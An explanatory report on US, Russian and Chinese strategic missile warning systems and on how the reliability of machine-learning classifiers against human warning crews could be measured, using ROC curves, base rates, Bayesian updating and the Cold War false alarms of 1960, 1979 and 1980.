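# Can machine learning detect a real strategic missile attack more reliably than human analysts, and how would that be tested?

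## How missile attack warning works

Missile attack warning means detecting long-range missiles in flight and judging whether they amount to an attack. The United States, Russia and China each run a strategic warning system made up of infrared sensors on satellites, large ground radars, software that combines their readings, and crews who explain the readings to national leaders. Strategic warning is distinct from theater warning, which covers the shorter-range missiles that armies often fire in regional wars. No country has ever launched a strategic missile attack, so every alarm of one has been false.

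Some experts think that machine learning, which is software that learns from examples instead of following hand-written rules, could catch false alarms by comparing sensor data faster than a crew can. Others reply that nobody can train or test such software without data from a real attack. Both arguments depend on which step of the warning process the software would take over.

### One launch, minute by minute

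An intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM) fired from Russia would take around 30 minutes to reach the United States, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2024). *The U.S. Nuclear Launch Decision Process* (Blair, 2019) gives a detailed but unofficial stage-by-stage timeline of what would happen in those 30 minutes. Bruce Blair was a former missile launch officer who spent decades studying nuclear command.

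An infrared satellite detects a missile's exhaust plume about one minute after launch. The missile is very bright in infrared while its engines burn, which lasts four to seven minutes. It then coasts and is much harder for a warning satellite to follow. A single satellite measures the plume's direction and brightness but not its distance, so operators prefer to have two satellites view it from different angles, which gives its position in three dimensions. Software links successive readings that may come from the same moving object into a series called a track.

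By minute four, warning teams must rate their initial confidence that missiles threaten North America as none, medium or high. The teams work at NORAD, the joint US-Canadian command that warns of attack on the continent, and at US Strategic Command (STRATCOM), which runs US nuclear forces. If the rating is medium or high, staff spend the next five minutes reaching the president and whichever advisers they can find. STRATCOM's commander then has about a minute to describe the threat and the response options.

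Radars detect the missiles only after this, because they need a clear line of sight and the curve of the Earth hides a missile until it has climbed high and come closer. In Blair's timeline, the ground radars detect the missiles between minutes 10 and 15, the teams confirm that an attack is underway, and computers update the predicted impact points. By then the president may already have heard the strike options, based on infrared evidence and a crew's interpretation of it. The president deliberates until about minute 17. Launch orders go out by minute 20, and American ICBMs leave their silos between minutes 22 and 27. The first Russian warheads arrive between minutes 27 and 30.

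Blair's schedule leaves the president about seven minutes to decide. The Congressional Research Service cites analysts who put it at less than ten, and the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a nonprofit that works on nuclear risk, puts it at two or three minutes at best. Each figure comes from subtracting assumed times for detection and launch from half an hour, and nobody has measured any of them.

A missile from a submarine near the American coast might arrive in half the time. By Blair's timeline, the briefing ends at minute 10, and the first ICBM leaves its silo five minutes after the president gives the order. Even if the president did not deliberate at all, the first ICBM would launch at minute 15, just as the submarine's missiles landed. The warning chain described here is for ballistic missiles, and Blair expects stealthy cruise missiles launched from submarines off the coast to escape detection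 for their whole flight.

### Detection, discrimination and notification

STRATCOM set out its procedures in 2011 in Strategic Instruction 534-16. The Nautilus Institute, a security research group, obtained a redacted copy in 2018 through a freedom of information request. Hayes (2026), the institute's director, quotes it at length in *Analysis of USSTRATCOM Strategic Instruction 534-16 “Missile Warning and NUDET Detection Operations”* ("NUDET" is short for nuclear detonation). He cautions that newer rules may have superseded the instruction and that much of the equipment has probably changed. The broad organization lasted at least another decade, since a later directive (U.S. Space Force, 2022) still assigns this work to space warning units within the same Integrated Tactical Warning and Attack Assessment system.

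STRATCOM divides warning into three roles:

- Detection is identifying a missile launch or nuclear detonation against a background of noise, such as aurora, solar glare and interference, and against the known satellites.
- Discrimination is the analysis that separates events that threaten US interests from events that do not, using characteristics such as location and direction of flight.
- Notification is sending the results to command centers, by computer link or by voice.

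A Russian rocket carrying a weather satellite should pass the first test and fail the second: it is a real launch, and it threatens nobody. (Missile defense engineers also use "discrimination" for telling warheads from decoys, which is a different problem.)

Attack assessment, the decision that detected launches are a deliberate attack, differs from each of these roles. For North America, the instruction assigns that decision to NORAD's commander. The distinction matters for any claim about software because a single missile heading for Alaska might be the start of a war, a test that has gone wrong or an unauthorized launch, and its plume would look the same in all three cases.

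STRATCOM concedes that, in each role, a sensor system that is better at picking up faint or odd events also produces more anomalous reports. Operators can adjust the balance, but "the anomalous report potential can never be eliminated." In statistical terms, they are setting a threshold, the level of evidence at which a person or program reports a warning. Lowering the threshold means fewer missed attacks but more false alarms.

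The instruction strikes that balance differently for strategic and theater warning. Strategic warning must be "timely, accurate, continuous, unambiguous," because the decisions that follow from it leave so little room for error. Theater commanders, whose troops may have only a few minutes to react, have adopted "assured" warning, in which crews report as fast as possible and accept a greater likelihood of false reports. The standards differ because a false theater alarm mostly sends people into shelters unnecessarily, while a false strategic alarm could help to start a nuclear war. Hayes doubts that the strategic standard is realistic, since information in a real emergency is normally degraded, and thinks that procedures that assume "unambiguous" data may mislead their users.

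To guard against slips, a theater crew operator in peacetime must take two separate actions to release a missile report, such as pressing the release button twice. In a crisis or war, the site commander may reduce this to one. The instruction defines a "false report" as one that does not meet the release criteria or describes an event that never happened, and a "mission failure" as a real missile event for which the operator did not release a report.

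Theater and strategic warning share satellites and a ground station, so the same infrared data can feed both. This makes theater warning an obvious place to try new software. But theater warning tolerates false reports, so software that does well there may still not be reliable enough for strategic warning, which does not tolerate them.

### Two kinds of sensor

The main technical guard against a false strategic alarm is dual phenomenology. *Presidential Decision Time Regarding Nuclear Weapons Employment* (Chambers, Warden et al., 2019), a study that Congress required, uses a Defense Department handbook's definition of the term, which is confirmation by "two independent information sources using different physical principles." In practice, the two sources are infrared sensors and radar. Sunlight glinting off high cloud can resemble a missile's exhaust plume to an infrared sensor, but it produces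 no radar echo. Radar also picks up satellites that pass through its beam, and these have no plume for an infrared sensor to detect.

The practice protects against an error that affects one kind of sensor. It protects much less against a common-cause failure, in which one fault misleads several supposedly independent checks at once. If both data streams run through the same faulty computer, using sensors that rely on different physics does not protect against the computer's errors. The American false alarms of 1979 and 1980 came from roughly this sort of fault, in the warning computers rather than the sensors.

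Chambers and colleagues describe two further checks. Human analysts interpret the data and consider whether an attack makes sense given the international situation, and a conference of officers then brings in other sources. According to the study, a signal must satisfy the dual criterion before anyone assesses it as a viable threat. This seems to conflict slightly with Blair's timeline, in which the president hears of the threat before the radars have detected anything. The rule probably governs the final assessment and not the first phone call. If so, a false infrared alarm can use up several minutes of the president's decision time before radar data can contradict it.

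### Launch on warning

Warning errors matter much more because leaders can act on them before the warheads are due. Launch on warning is the option to fire one's own missiles after sensors report an attack and before it lands. Many writers call it "launch under attack." Chambers and colleagues avoid both terms because of their associations and instead write "employ before destruction," which describes the motive. Submarines at sea are hard to find and bombers can take off, but ICBMs sit in silos whose positions the other side knows and can't be moved out of the way.

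The first American early warning radars gave about fifteen minutes' notice, which allowed only a rudimentary version of the option, according to the National Security Archive, a research group that publishes declassified records. Infrared satellites made the option more workable in the early 1970s. Records that the Archive collected (2019) show that it entered US war plans under Presidents Carter and Reagan.

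Under launch on warning, the president has to decide whether to launch before it is clear that the attack is real. Without that policy, a false alarm would become clear after half an hour, when nothing had exploded. The Congressional Research Service repeats Blair's point that a launch order cannot be reversed. Launch on warning also depends on detecting real attacks, because if one is missed, the president loses the chance to use the silo-based missiles before they are destroyed.

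Critics and defenders disagree about how dangerous this is in practice. Critics point to the false warnings of the Cold War. Defenders answer that a president can always wait, and that no group of advisers is likely to read ambiguous data as an all-out attack. Chambers and colleagues mostly side with the defenders, and rate the chance of a massive launch when there is no threat as extremely low. The United States keeps the option, but its policy across several administrations has been not to rely on it.

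That argument is strongest in quiet times. Analysts who discount an alarm because relations with Moscow are calm would presumably believe the same alarm more readily during a war, so context is least useful as a check when a mistake is most likely to lead to action. The study itself places the greater risk of miscalculation in the middle of a conflict.

Without better detection, the president could still reduce the risk of acting on a false warning by ordering a delayed strike and canceling it if the warning proved false. Admiral James Winnefeld, a former NORAD commander, proposed this posture, called "decide under attack," and *Prove It Before You Use It* (Falcone, Cefalu et al., 2023) favors it.

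### The systems in late 2026

The United States has just moved to a new generation of missile warning satellites and ended the Defense Support Program (DSP), which launched its first satellite in 1970. *Space Force Sunsets Last 1970s-Era Missile Warning Satellites* (Albon, 2026) reported on October 1 that the Space Force moved the last two DSP satellites into a graveyard orbit after an exercise in early September. The program had grown to 23 satellites, which detected forest fires and volcanic eruptions as well as missiles.

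The Space-Based Infrared System (SBIRS) is now the main satellite system for missile warning. It has six satellites in geosynchronous orbit, 36,000 kilometers up, which keep pace with the Earth's rotation, plus sensors on other satellites in long elliptical orbits that cover the far north. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Space-Based Infrared System*, two of those northern sensors are active and two are in reserve. The scanning sensor on the geosynchronous satellites is three times as sensitive as DSP's and returns to the same spot twice as often. This helps crews, but it also means that decades of recorded launches come from a sensor unlike the one now in use.

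Space Operations Command accepted new data-processing software at Buckley Space Force Base in Colorado on September 23, 2025. It was the second delivery from FORGE (Future Operationally Resilient Ground Evolution), a program that will handle data from SBIRS and its successors. The command describes the software as faster, more accurate and more automated, but does not mention machine learning. Hayes assumes that AI applications already supplement the warning system, but names none.

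The first next-generation satellite was complete and available for launch by January 2026, according to Sodders in *Space System Command Celebrates Five Year Anniversary*. In April, the U.S. Space Force proposed dropping the two polar satellites planned to go with it and relying on larger numbers of satellites in low and medium orbits, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Space Force Proposes Canceling Polar Missile Warning Program*. The Space Force also began operating a new radar, the Long Range Discrimination Radar, in December 2025.

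Russia has the same two kinds of sensor, infrared satellites and a network of large radars around its borders. Much less is publicly known about how its crews weigh the sensor data.

China's system is newer. The US Defense Department credits it with several large radars and with infrared satellites, and believes they are meant to allow a counterstrike before an enemy's first strike detonates. China therefore has the hardware for dual phenomenology, but Richter and Tom (2026), in *Experts Indicate Evolving Safeguards for Early Warning Counterstrike Posture*, think it probably doesn't use dual phenomenology in practice. Chinese military researchers write a great deal about fusing data from many sensors into one verdict, often with machine learning, and several expect AI to help tell real alarms from false ones. Fusion can hide what each sensor contributed, making it impossible to check one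 against another. Richter and Tom base their assessment on journals and textbooks, and they acknowledge that high confidence is not possible. They do not expect China to automate retaliation. In November 2024, Presidents Xi and Biden both affirmed that humans should stay in control of nuclear decisions.

### What software does already

Machine learning would be added to a missile warning process that has used computers for decades and is already partly automatic. The table shows which steps of the American process are done by software and which by people. The procedures come from SI 534-16 and the times from Blair.

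| Step | Software | People |
|---|---|---|
| Detecting and tracking a plume (from minute 1) | Picks out hot sources, joins readings into tracks, prepares event reports | Operators check events and release reports |
| Discrimination | Estimates direction of flight and area at risk | Crews judge whether the event is a threat |
| Initial confidence (by minute 4) | Displays and transmits data | NORAD and STRATCOM teams choose none, medium or high |
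| Radar confirmation (minutes 10 to 15) | Tracks objects, updates predicted impact points | Teams confirm the attack or report a false alarm |
| Attack assessment | Displays and transmits data | NORAD's commander decides |
| Decision to launch | None | The president alone decides |

The division between people and machines is less clear near the top of the table than it looks. STRATCOM's definition of detection allows "the sensor system and or operator" to release a notification, and it is unclear from the public text how often a machine does so without a person. The division is clearer near the bottom, where people make the assessment and the decision and use software as a display.

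### Classifiers, scores and general-purpose models

A classifier is the kind of machine learning that fits most naturally into the upper rows. It takes a description of a case and returns a score for each label the case might have. Here the case would be a track, described by how its brightness changes, how it moves and where it began. The labels might be "missile," "space rocket," "wildfire" and "glare."

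To build one, developers collect tracks whose true explanation they know and divide them into training data and test data. An algorithm repeatedly adjusts the program's internal numbers until its scores mostly agree with the known labels in the training data. The developers then run the finished program on the test data and count its errors. They keep the two sets separate because a program can fit the quirks of its training examples and then fail on anything new. Falcone and colleagues give the example of a system trained too closely on known Russian and Chinese missiles, which might misclassify a new North Korean one.

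The score is usually a number between 0 and 1. A score of 0.97 for "missile" means a 97 percent chance that the track is a missile only if about 97 in 100 tracks with that score turn out to be missiles. Developers have to check this on cases like those the program will handle in use. Somebody must also choose the threshold. For the same program, a threshold of 0.5 might suit a theater commander but be far too low for NORAD.

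A classifier also changes what the crew sees. Falcone and colleagues point out that an operator reading radar data determines whether a missile is there. If an algorithm analyzes the data instead, the operator may see only its result, and would then have less information for checking a result that seems wrong.

Developers train general-purpose AI models, the kind behind chatbots, on enormous collections of text, images and computer code. These models can take in almost any information, including sensor summaries, intelligence reports and news. Unlike a track classifier, which can only label tracks, a general-purpose model could attempt the attack assessment itself by reasoning about motives and context, much as a staff officer would. Its errors would be harder to count because it would produce an argument about one situation rather than scores for thousands of similar tracks. A classifier's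 good results on rocket plumes don't show that a chatbot can judge Moscow's intentions, and a chatbot that discusses deterrence well may still mistake sunlight for a plume.

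## What "more reliable" means when attacks are almost unknown

Software can be "more reliable" than a crew only on a specific question, and only once someone has decided how much each kind of error counts. A crew looking at a new track needs to know whether it is a missile or rocket, whether it is coming toward the country, and whether somebody has deliberately attacked. A person or program can get one of these right and another wrong.

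### Three questions about one track

STRATCOM's rules count even a harmless satellite launch as a "missile event." The category, as Hayes quotes it, also covers anti-aircraft missiles and objects re-entering from space. A program that reports a satellite launch as a missile event is therefore correct, but it makes a mistake if it then predicts an impact in Ohio.

A test shot is harder to tell from an attack, because the missile may be the same type that would carry warheads in a war. Its plume looks like an attacking missile's, and only its path shows that it is heading for a test range. *The Probability of Accidental Nuclear War* (Marsh, 1985), a Naval Postgraduate School thesis on NORAD's warning process, explains that NORAD follows test shots even when intelligence has announced them, because they exercise the system. Crews therefore get regular practice at recognizing missiles and working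 out where they are going.

When a submarine fires a single missile toward the coast, sensor data can be used to answer the first two questions but not the third. Russia faced a version of this problem in 1995, when a Norwegian research rocket looked like it might be a Trident missile from a submarine. Russia correctly detected a launch but misjudged the rocket's purpose. Barrett, Baum and Hostetler (2013), in the appendix to *Analyzing and Reducing the Risks of Inadvertent Nuclear War*, rate the Russian alert as roughly equal to the most serious kind of American warning conference.

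| Event | Missile or rocket? | Coming here? | Deliberate attack? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sunlight on high cloud | No | No | No |
| Satellite launch | Yes | No | No |
| Test shot at a distant range | Yes | No | No |
| Test shot that goes badly off course | Yes | Perhaps | No |
| One submarine-launched missile heading for the coast | Yes | Yes | Sensors alone can't settle it |

Some weapons are hard to place in a single column. General James Dickinson, then head of US Space Command, told the Senate that China had launched an ICBM on a fractional orbit in mid-2021 (Dickinson (2023), in *Fiscal Year 2024 Priorities and Posture of United States Space Command*). Such a missile enters orbit like a satellite but comes down before completing a full circuit. For part of its flight, observers can't tell from its path whether or where it will land.

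### Misses, false alarms and the threshold

*Analysis of USSTRATCOM SI 526-01* (Hayes, 2026) quotes STRATCOM's definition of launch crew reliability, which is the probability that a crew receives a valid order and does everything needed to fire. A crew that fired on any message, valid or not, would get a perfect score on that measure. Similarly, a warning crew that reported every track as an attack would never miss one. Measuring the reliability of warning therefore takes at least two numbers, the share of real attacks detected and the rate of false alarms.

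The miss rate is the share of real missiles, or real attacks, that go unreported. The false-alarm rate is the share of harmless cases that the crew or program reports. People easily confuse this with the share of alarms that are false, which can be very different. If harmless tracks vastly outnumber missiles, a program can report only 1 percent of the harmless ones and still be wrong in almost every report.

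Writers also disagree about what one false alarm is. Marsh counts six at NORAD from 1978 to 1980. An earlier model by Sennott and Crissey instead counted every conference that officers called to evaluate a possible threat, and Marsh objects that this is not NORAD's definition. Those conferences numbered between 43 and 255 a year from 1977 to 1983, by the figures that Barrett and colleagues give. So a promise to "halve false alarms" could mean preventing one a year or a hundred. (Anyone who reads further in this literature should know that Marsh calls a miss a "Type I error" and a false alarm a "Type II error," the reverse of the usual convention.)

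The trade-off between misses and false alarms, which Marsh treats as unavoidable, holds for one system working from one body of evidence. Suppose developers run a program on recorded tracks with known explanations, and the program gives each track a score. With the threshold at its maximum, the program reports nothing, so it misses every missile and raises no false alarms. As the developers lower the threshold step by step, the misses fall and the false alarms rise. Plotting the two rates at each step gives a curve, which engineers call the receiver operating characteristic, or ROC, curve. (They usually plot detections instead of misses, which carries the same information.)

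Changing the threshold only moves the program along its curve. Better sensors or software can produce a new curve with fewer errors of both kinds, which is what "more reliable" should mean.

Comparing a machine and a crew at different thresholds doesn't show which is better unless one makes fewer errors of both kinds. In an invented example, a crew misses 1 launch in 100 and reports 5 false tracks in 100, while a program misses 3 launches in 100 and reports 1 false track in 100. The program's developers could truthfully advertise an 80 percent cut in false alarms, but the program may just have a higher threshold for reporting. A fair test would lower that threshold until the program also misses 1 launch in 100, then count its false alarms again. At that miss rate, the program is better than the crew if it reports 3 false tracks in 100 and worse if it reports 8.

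A crew's curve is harder to draw because a crew has no threshold that an evaluator can adjust. But warning teams already rate their confidence as none, medium or high, and an evaluator can use those ratings to plot two points on the curve. The first counts both "medium" and "high" as reports of an attack, and the second counts only "high."

The curve does not show whether a program is calibrated, meaning that its scores match how often it turns out to be right. Halving all of a calibrated program's scores would leave its curve unchanged, because the tracks would stay in the same order, but would make its probabilities wrong. Calibration matters most when somebody has to combine the score with other information, as a NORAD commander does. Checking the calibration of "medium confidence" requires assigning it a number first.

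### Speed and availability

A system can get faster without getting more accurate. After an Iranian missile attack on Israel, Captain Olivia Lane reworked her unit's procedures and sped up missile warnings by more than 80 percent, according to the U.S. Space Force's *CFC Leaders Tout "Carnivore" Mindset and Combat Readiness*. That may have saved lives, but the figure doesn't measure how many of the warnings were correct. STRATCOM grades theater warning on ten measures of effectiveness, which the censors removed from the public text. Hayes thinks they include message delay and the time between warning and impact. If so, a system could score very well on them by being quick.

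Speed affects accuracy indirectly, since a faster analysis leaves more time to wait for radar data. A fair comparison therefore has the crew and the program judge at the same minute, because judging from infrared alone at minute 4 is a different task from judging at minute 12, when radar data has arrived.

Availability is the share of time that the system is working and watching the right area. STRATCOM's instruction rates each type of sensor green if it covers at least 75 percent of the threat area, yellow if it covers at least 25 but less than 75 percent, and red if it covers less than 25 percent. A type of sensor rated green can therefore leave a quarter of the area uncovered. A perfect classifier that was down 1 percent of the time would detect nothing for more than three and a half days a year, and a test that counted only the tracks it processed would not show these outages.

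In a crisis, an outage can cause a false alarm. Barrett and colleagues, drawing on Blair's research, report that NORAD was worried enough about sabotage and jamming to treat the unexplained loss of a sensor as a sign of attack. New software that crashed more often than the old could therefore make warning less safe, even if its judgments were better.

### One launch among 1,200 false tracks

The best-known figures on false tracks come from Sodders (2023), *Inaugural “Fight Tonight” Winning Innovation Project Currently in Software Development*, a Space Force article about a competition for staff ideas. Sodders reports that personnel track more than 6,500 potential missile events a month, with some 1,200 false alarms for every real event. The winning idea was a machine-learning filter that removed 80 percent of false tracks in a proof-of-concept study without discarding any real events.

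At those rates, the chance that a randomly picked track is real, called the base rate, is about 0.08 percent. A program that labeled every track "false" would be right more than 99.9 percent of the time but would miss every real one, so overall accuracy is a poor measure.

The filter leaves 240 false tracks for each real one, so a track that survives it has about a 0.4 percent chance of being real. This is a big improvement for the operators, whose load falls from about 217 tracks a day to about 43, but it does little to help anyone decide whether a single track is real. To make a surviving track as likely to be real as false, the filter would have to remove 99.92 percent of the false ones.

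Strategic warning requires far more than that. If every false track that passed the filter became an attack alarm, limiting these alarms to one every ten years would mean passing no more than about one track in 780,000. Two programs that perform identically when they pass 1 percent of false tracks may differ greatly at that much lower rate, the only part of the curve that matters to NORAD. The base rate also changes with the hardware. John Stengel of Northrop Grumman, which is developing the filter, told C4ISRNET that more sensitive sensors produce more false tracks.

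There is a serious problem with these figures, however. If 6,500 potential events a month include one real event for every 1,200 false ones, there are only five or six real events a month. Other published counts are much higher:

- Hayes cites a 2025 video in which a quiet "cold shift" at Buckley sees 6 to 20 missiles.
- Everstine, in *Spacecom*, reports that US Space Command had tracked more than 11,000 launches since Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022. Dickinson apparently gave that figure in April 2023, about 14 months into the war.
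- Grim (2025), in *A Changing of the Guard for Missile Warning Guardians*, has a Space Force general crediting the missile warning unit with "thousands" of launches in two years.
- Tangermann, in *Space Force Launches Satellite to Detect Enemy Missiles*, quotes a figure of more than 1,000 ballistic missile launches a year worldwide.

| What the count covers | Real launches per month |
|---|---|
| Real events among 6,500 potential ones | 5 or 6 |
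| Ballistic missile launches worldwide | More than 80 |
| "Thousands" of launches in two years | At least 80 or so |
| Launches tracked since the invasion of Ukraine | About 800 |
| 6 to 20 missiles per quiet shift, with two or three shifts a day | 360 to 1,800 |

With 800 real launches a month, 1,200 false tracks for each would make almost a million, about 150 times the published figure of 6,500. The 2023 figures may count only some kinds of missile as "real events," while the other counts include short-range rockets fired in regional wars. The ratio may also cover only some of the sensors, since Reim's *New Northrop Algorithms To Reduce SBIRS False Missile Tracks By 80%* links the false tracks to the SBIRS satellites in geosynchronous orbit. Or the 1,200 and the 6,500 may come from different stages of processing. Different dates don't explain the gap, because the Ukraine count covers roughly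 the same period as the 6,500 figure.

No official source supports any of these explanations, so for now the counts conflict. If 800 of the 6,500 monthly events are real, there are only about seven false tracks for each launch, and a track that survives the filter is real about 41 percent of the time instead of 0.4 percent. Outsiders can't tell which figure is closer to what a Buckley operator sees. Anyone evaluating the filter would first need the Space Force to say what it counts as an event.

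### From a track to an attack

Bayes' rule is the formula for updating a probability when new evidence arrives. It is simplest in terms of odds, meaning the chance that something is true divided by the chance that it is false:

odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

The prior odds are the odds that a claim is true before considering the evidence. The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. The filter passes every real track and one false track in five, so passing it has a likelihood ratio of 5 and multiplies the prior odds by 5, whichever monthly count is correct. Prior odds of 1 to 1,200 become 1 to 240, the same answer as before.

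The rule also shows how a program can lose its calibration. Suppose developers train a program on equal numbers of real and false tracks, and its scores are accurate for that mixture. A score of 0.9 then means the odds are 9 to 1 that a track is real. If the program is used where there are 1,200 false tracks for each real one, the same score means odds of 9 to 1,200, or about a 0.7 percent chance that the track is real.

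For a whole attack, nobody knows the prior. *What Are the Odds* (2013), an article on the probability of nuclear war, calls classical statistics "woefully inadequate" when data are so scarce, and turns to Bayesian reasoning. That allows a calculation, but only from a stated assumption. So assume, purely for illustration, that:

- a strategic attack has a 1 in 1,000 chance of starting in any given year;
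- the infrared system would report 99 percent of such attacks;
- the infrared system produces a convincing false alarm of a large attack once every ten years.

Over a thousand years there would be about one real attack and a hundred false alarms, so an infrared alarm would have about a 1 percent chance of being real. The chance is that low because the prior odds of an attack in any particular half hour are about 1 to 17.5 million. The alarm is still extremely strong evidence, since it is roughly 173,000 times as likely in a half hour with an attack as in one without.

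Suppose that radar then confirms the attack, and that it would confirm every real attack the infrared system reports but only one in 1,000 of its false alarms. If the two sensors err independently, their likelihood ratios multiply, and the chance of a real attack rises to 91 percent. But if one in 20 false infrared alarms comes from a fault that also corrupts the radar data, radar confirmation has a likelihood ratio of only about 20, and the chance of a real attack is 16 percent. The James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies (2018) summarizes a 1987 chapter in which Ashton Carter argued that redundant sensors are very unlikely to give false reports at the same time unless they share a way of failing.

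| Assumed chance of attack per year | After infrared alarm | After independent radar confirmation | After radar confirmation, if 1 in 20 false alarms has a shared cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.1% | 50% | 2% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1% | 91% | 16% |
| 1 in 100 | 9% | 99% | 66% |
| 1 in 10 (a severe crisis) | 50% | 99.9% | 95% |

The same infrared alarm can imply almost no chance of war or an even chance, depending on which row of the table applies. According to *Bayesian Updating of the Probability of Nuclear Attack*, an abstract from Stanford's security center, such probabilities may be "fuzzy" because so little evidence supports them. The abstract also raises the question of how much that uncertainty should matter when the stakes are this high. A better classifier can improve the likelihood ratios but can't show the president which row applies.

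Intelligence about the other side's intentions can indicate roughly how likely an attack is before sensors detect a launch. The BBC's *'Sparring in space'* reports that crews at Buckley had advance notice of Iran's 2025 salvo against the American base at al-Udeid in Qatar. They therefore had good reason to believe the first track they saw.

NORAD's Cold War procedure used intelligence more crudely. Barrett and colleagues compare strategic intelligence to a Bayesian prior and quote Blair's account of how NORAD combined it with sensor data. Infrared, radar and intelligence carried equal weight, and positive signs from any two justified high confidence. In a crisis, intelligence would already be positive, so one sensor was enough. Bayes' rule does require moving down the table in a crisis if the danger really has risen, but a fixed rule gives a vague report of Soviet hostility as much weight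 as a radar track. In the bottom row of the table, that rule would assign "high confidence" to a single infrared alarm with an even chance of being false.

### What an error costs

Even a correct probability doesn't determine whether to report an attack. Let *p* be the probability that the attack is real, *M* the cost of missing a real attack and *F* the cost of a false alarm. Staying silent has an expected cost of *p* × *M*, and reporting has an expected cost of (1 − *p*) × *F*. Reporting is the better choice when

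*p* / (1 − *p*) > *F* / *M*

The threshold depends only on how bad a false alarm is relative to a miss. If the two errors are equally bad, the threshold is 50 percent. If a false alarm is five times as bad as a miss, it rises to 83 percent. If a miss is a thousand times as bad as a false alarm, as it might be for a theater commander whose false alarms only send troops into shelters, it falls to 0.1 percent. With a yearly chance of attack of 1 in 1,000, the unconfirmed infrared alarm has a 1 percent chance of being a real attack, which is enough to justify sending those troops to shelter but is far below the 83 percent threshold.

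*Minimization of Attack Risk with Bayesian Detection Criteria* proposes this sort of test for national leaders who must weigh the risks of action and inaction. *Probabilistic Warnings in National Security Crises* looks at an analyst deciding whether to alert a superior now or wait for more evidence. That choice, too, depends on perceived preferences as well as the signals.

The harm from an error also depends on what people do with the report. Waking a commander by mistake does very little harm. Bombers that take off by mistake can turn around, but missiles can't. Each action therefore needs its own threshold, and a change in launch policy changes the harm a false alarm can do even if the sensors and software stay the same. Marsh concluded that accidental nuclear war would become significantly more likely if the United States adopted a policy of launching on warning.

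People who agree about every probability can still disagree about the alarm threshold. One official may think the submarines at sea could retaliate whatever happens to the silos, so missing an attack would add little to the catastrophe. Another may think a country makes an attack more likely if it could lose its silos without responding. Part of that dispute is about facts, such as how many submarines would survive. The rest is about how much risk of starting a nuclear war by mistake is acceptable to avoid losing weapons in a real attack. Tests of sensors or software can't settle that, because they can only show how many false alarms each threshold would produce and how many attacks it would miss.

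Software developers can make this choice without noticing. A programmer who sets a calibrated classifier to report anything above 0.5, or who tunes it to make the fewest total errors, is treating a false alarm as exactly as bad as a missed attack.

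## What the record shows about human warning crews

The public record contains a fair amount of evidence about how warning crews handled false alarms, but none about how they would handle a real attack. Five false alarms are documented well enough to reconstruct. For this report, the most important details of each are what exposed the error and whether a program reading the same sensors could have used that information.

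### The moon over Greenland, October 1960

The US Air Force brought its first long-range missile warning radar into service at Thule, Greenland, at the start of October 1960. Each antenna sent out two fan-shaped beams, one 3.5 degrees above the horizon and one at 7 degrees. A climbing missile would cross the lower beam and then the upper one, and a computer would use the crossings to estimate where it was going.

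On October 5 the moon rose through the lower beam, and the alarm at NORAD went to level five, the highest. *Man and Machine* (Ahuja, 2013) quotes the sociologist Donald MacKenzie's account, in which level five meant a 99.9 percent likelihood of attack. Time's *Reaching for the Moon* reports that the radar echoes came back from the moon, 240,000 miles away, after 2.6 seconds, but looked the same on the screens as echoes from much nearer missiles.

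NORAD's officers treated the alarm as false because the computer predicted no impact points, according to both the Air Force's official history of these radars (Ray, *History of BMEWS 1957-1964*) and a study for the Defense Department (Wainstein, Cremeans and colleagues, *The Evolution of US Strategic Command and Control and Warning 1945-1972*). Ray adds that the moon took 20 minutes to move from the lower beam to the upper one, about two-thirds of an ICBM's flight time.

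In MacKenzie's version, a second reason was that the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, was at the United Nations in New York, and NORAD's deputy commander thought Moscow was unlikely to attack while Khrushchev was there. Neither official account of the alarm mentions Khrushchev. Nobody seems to have recorded how long the doubt lasted. *The Moon and Nuclear War* (Wright, 2015) notes that some accounts describe a calm check and others a sense of panic.

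Engineers soon filtered out the moon. Ray reports that later false alarms came from vehicles driving near the antennas, then maintenance equipment, then satellites, and that engineers fixed each problem after it appeared. The 99.9 percent figure can only have covered causes that the designers had thought of.

### Exercise data at NORAD, November 1979

On November 9, 1979, screens at several American command posts showed a mass Soviet attack, which the National Security Archive puts at 1,400 missiles. *NORAD False Alarm* (Odom, Brzezinski and Brown, 1979) includes Defense Secretary Harold Brown's explanation to President Carter. A simulated attack had entered NORAD's live display, and the staff could not tell at first that it was false.

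Doubts began within about a minute. Strategic Air Command (SAC), which ran the bombers and land-based missiles, and the Pentagon both received some sensor data directly, and this data did not match the display. NORAD's screen showed more than 200 submarine-launched missiles on their way, but the radars that should have been tracking them were working normally and detected nothing. The warning satellites detected nothing either. Brown says that officers ruled the attack spurious in less than six minutes. The Air Force Historical Foundation's *November 9, 1979* gives eight minutes. In the meantime, ten fighters and the president's airborne command post had taken off, though the president was not aboard.

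Newspapers reported that somebody had loaded the wrong tape. The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012) calls this a distortion, because the data came from software that was testing NORAD's computers, and nobody knows why the data moved into the live display. NORAD's commander later admitted that the exact failure could not be reproduced.

The Union of Concerned Scientists' *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing* points out that officers were skeptical from the start because relations with Moscow were fairly calm. This political context probably made the sensor data easier to believe, but it was the data that showed the alarm was false.

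The most famous story about the November alarm may actually be about the one in June 1980. In Robert Gates's memoir, an aide woke Zbigniew Brzezinski, Carter's national security adviser, at three in the morning to report 250 missiles, then called back to say 2,200. But Forden, in *False Alarms in the Nuclear Age*, puts the November alarm shortly before 9 a.m. The June alarm did begin in the middle of the night, with displays of 220 and 2,020 missiles, so someone may have merged the two in memory.

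### The faulty chip, June 1980

At 2:26 a.m. on June 3, 1980, SAC's display showed two submarine-launched missiles heading for the United States. Two sources give the sequence of events in detail. *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (Hart and Goldwater, 1980) is a report by two senators, and *False Missile Alert* (Department of Defense, 1980) is another memo from Brown to Carter.

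| Time after first display | What happened |
|---|---|
| 18 seconds | SAC's count of missiles rises, quickly reaching 200 |
| Under 2 minutes | SAC orders bomber crews to their aircraft to start engines |
| 6 minutes | SAC's display shows 2,020 missiles |
| 12 minutes | The Pentagon's display shows 200 missiles, then 220 ICBMs that have supposedly already landed |
| 32 minutes | Officers end the conference that they had called to assess the threat |

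The cause was a chip in the machine that turned NORAD's data into messages for the other command posts. NORAD constantly sent these messages to check the lines, with zeros where the number of missiles would go, and the chip was randomly replacing zeros with twos. NORAD's own screens stayed clear because they received their data by another route, and NORAD could not see what it was transmitting.

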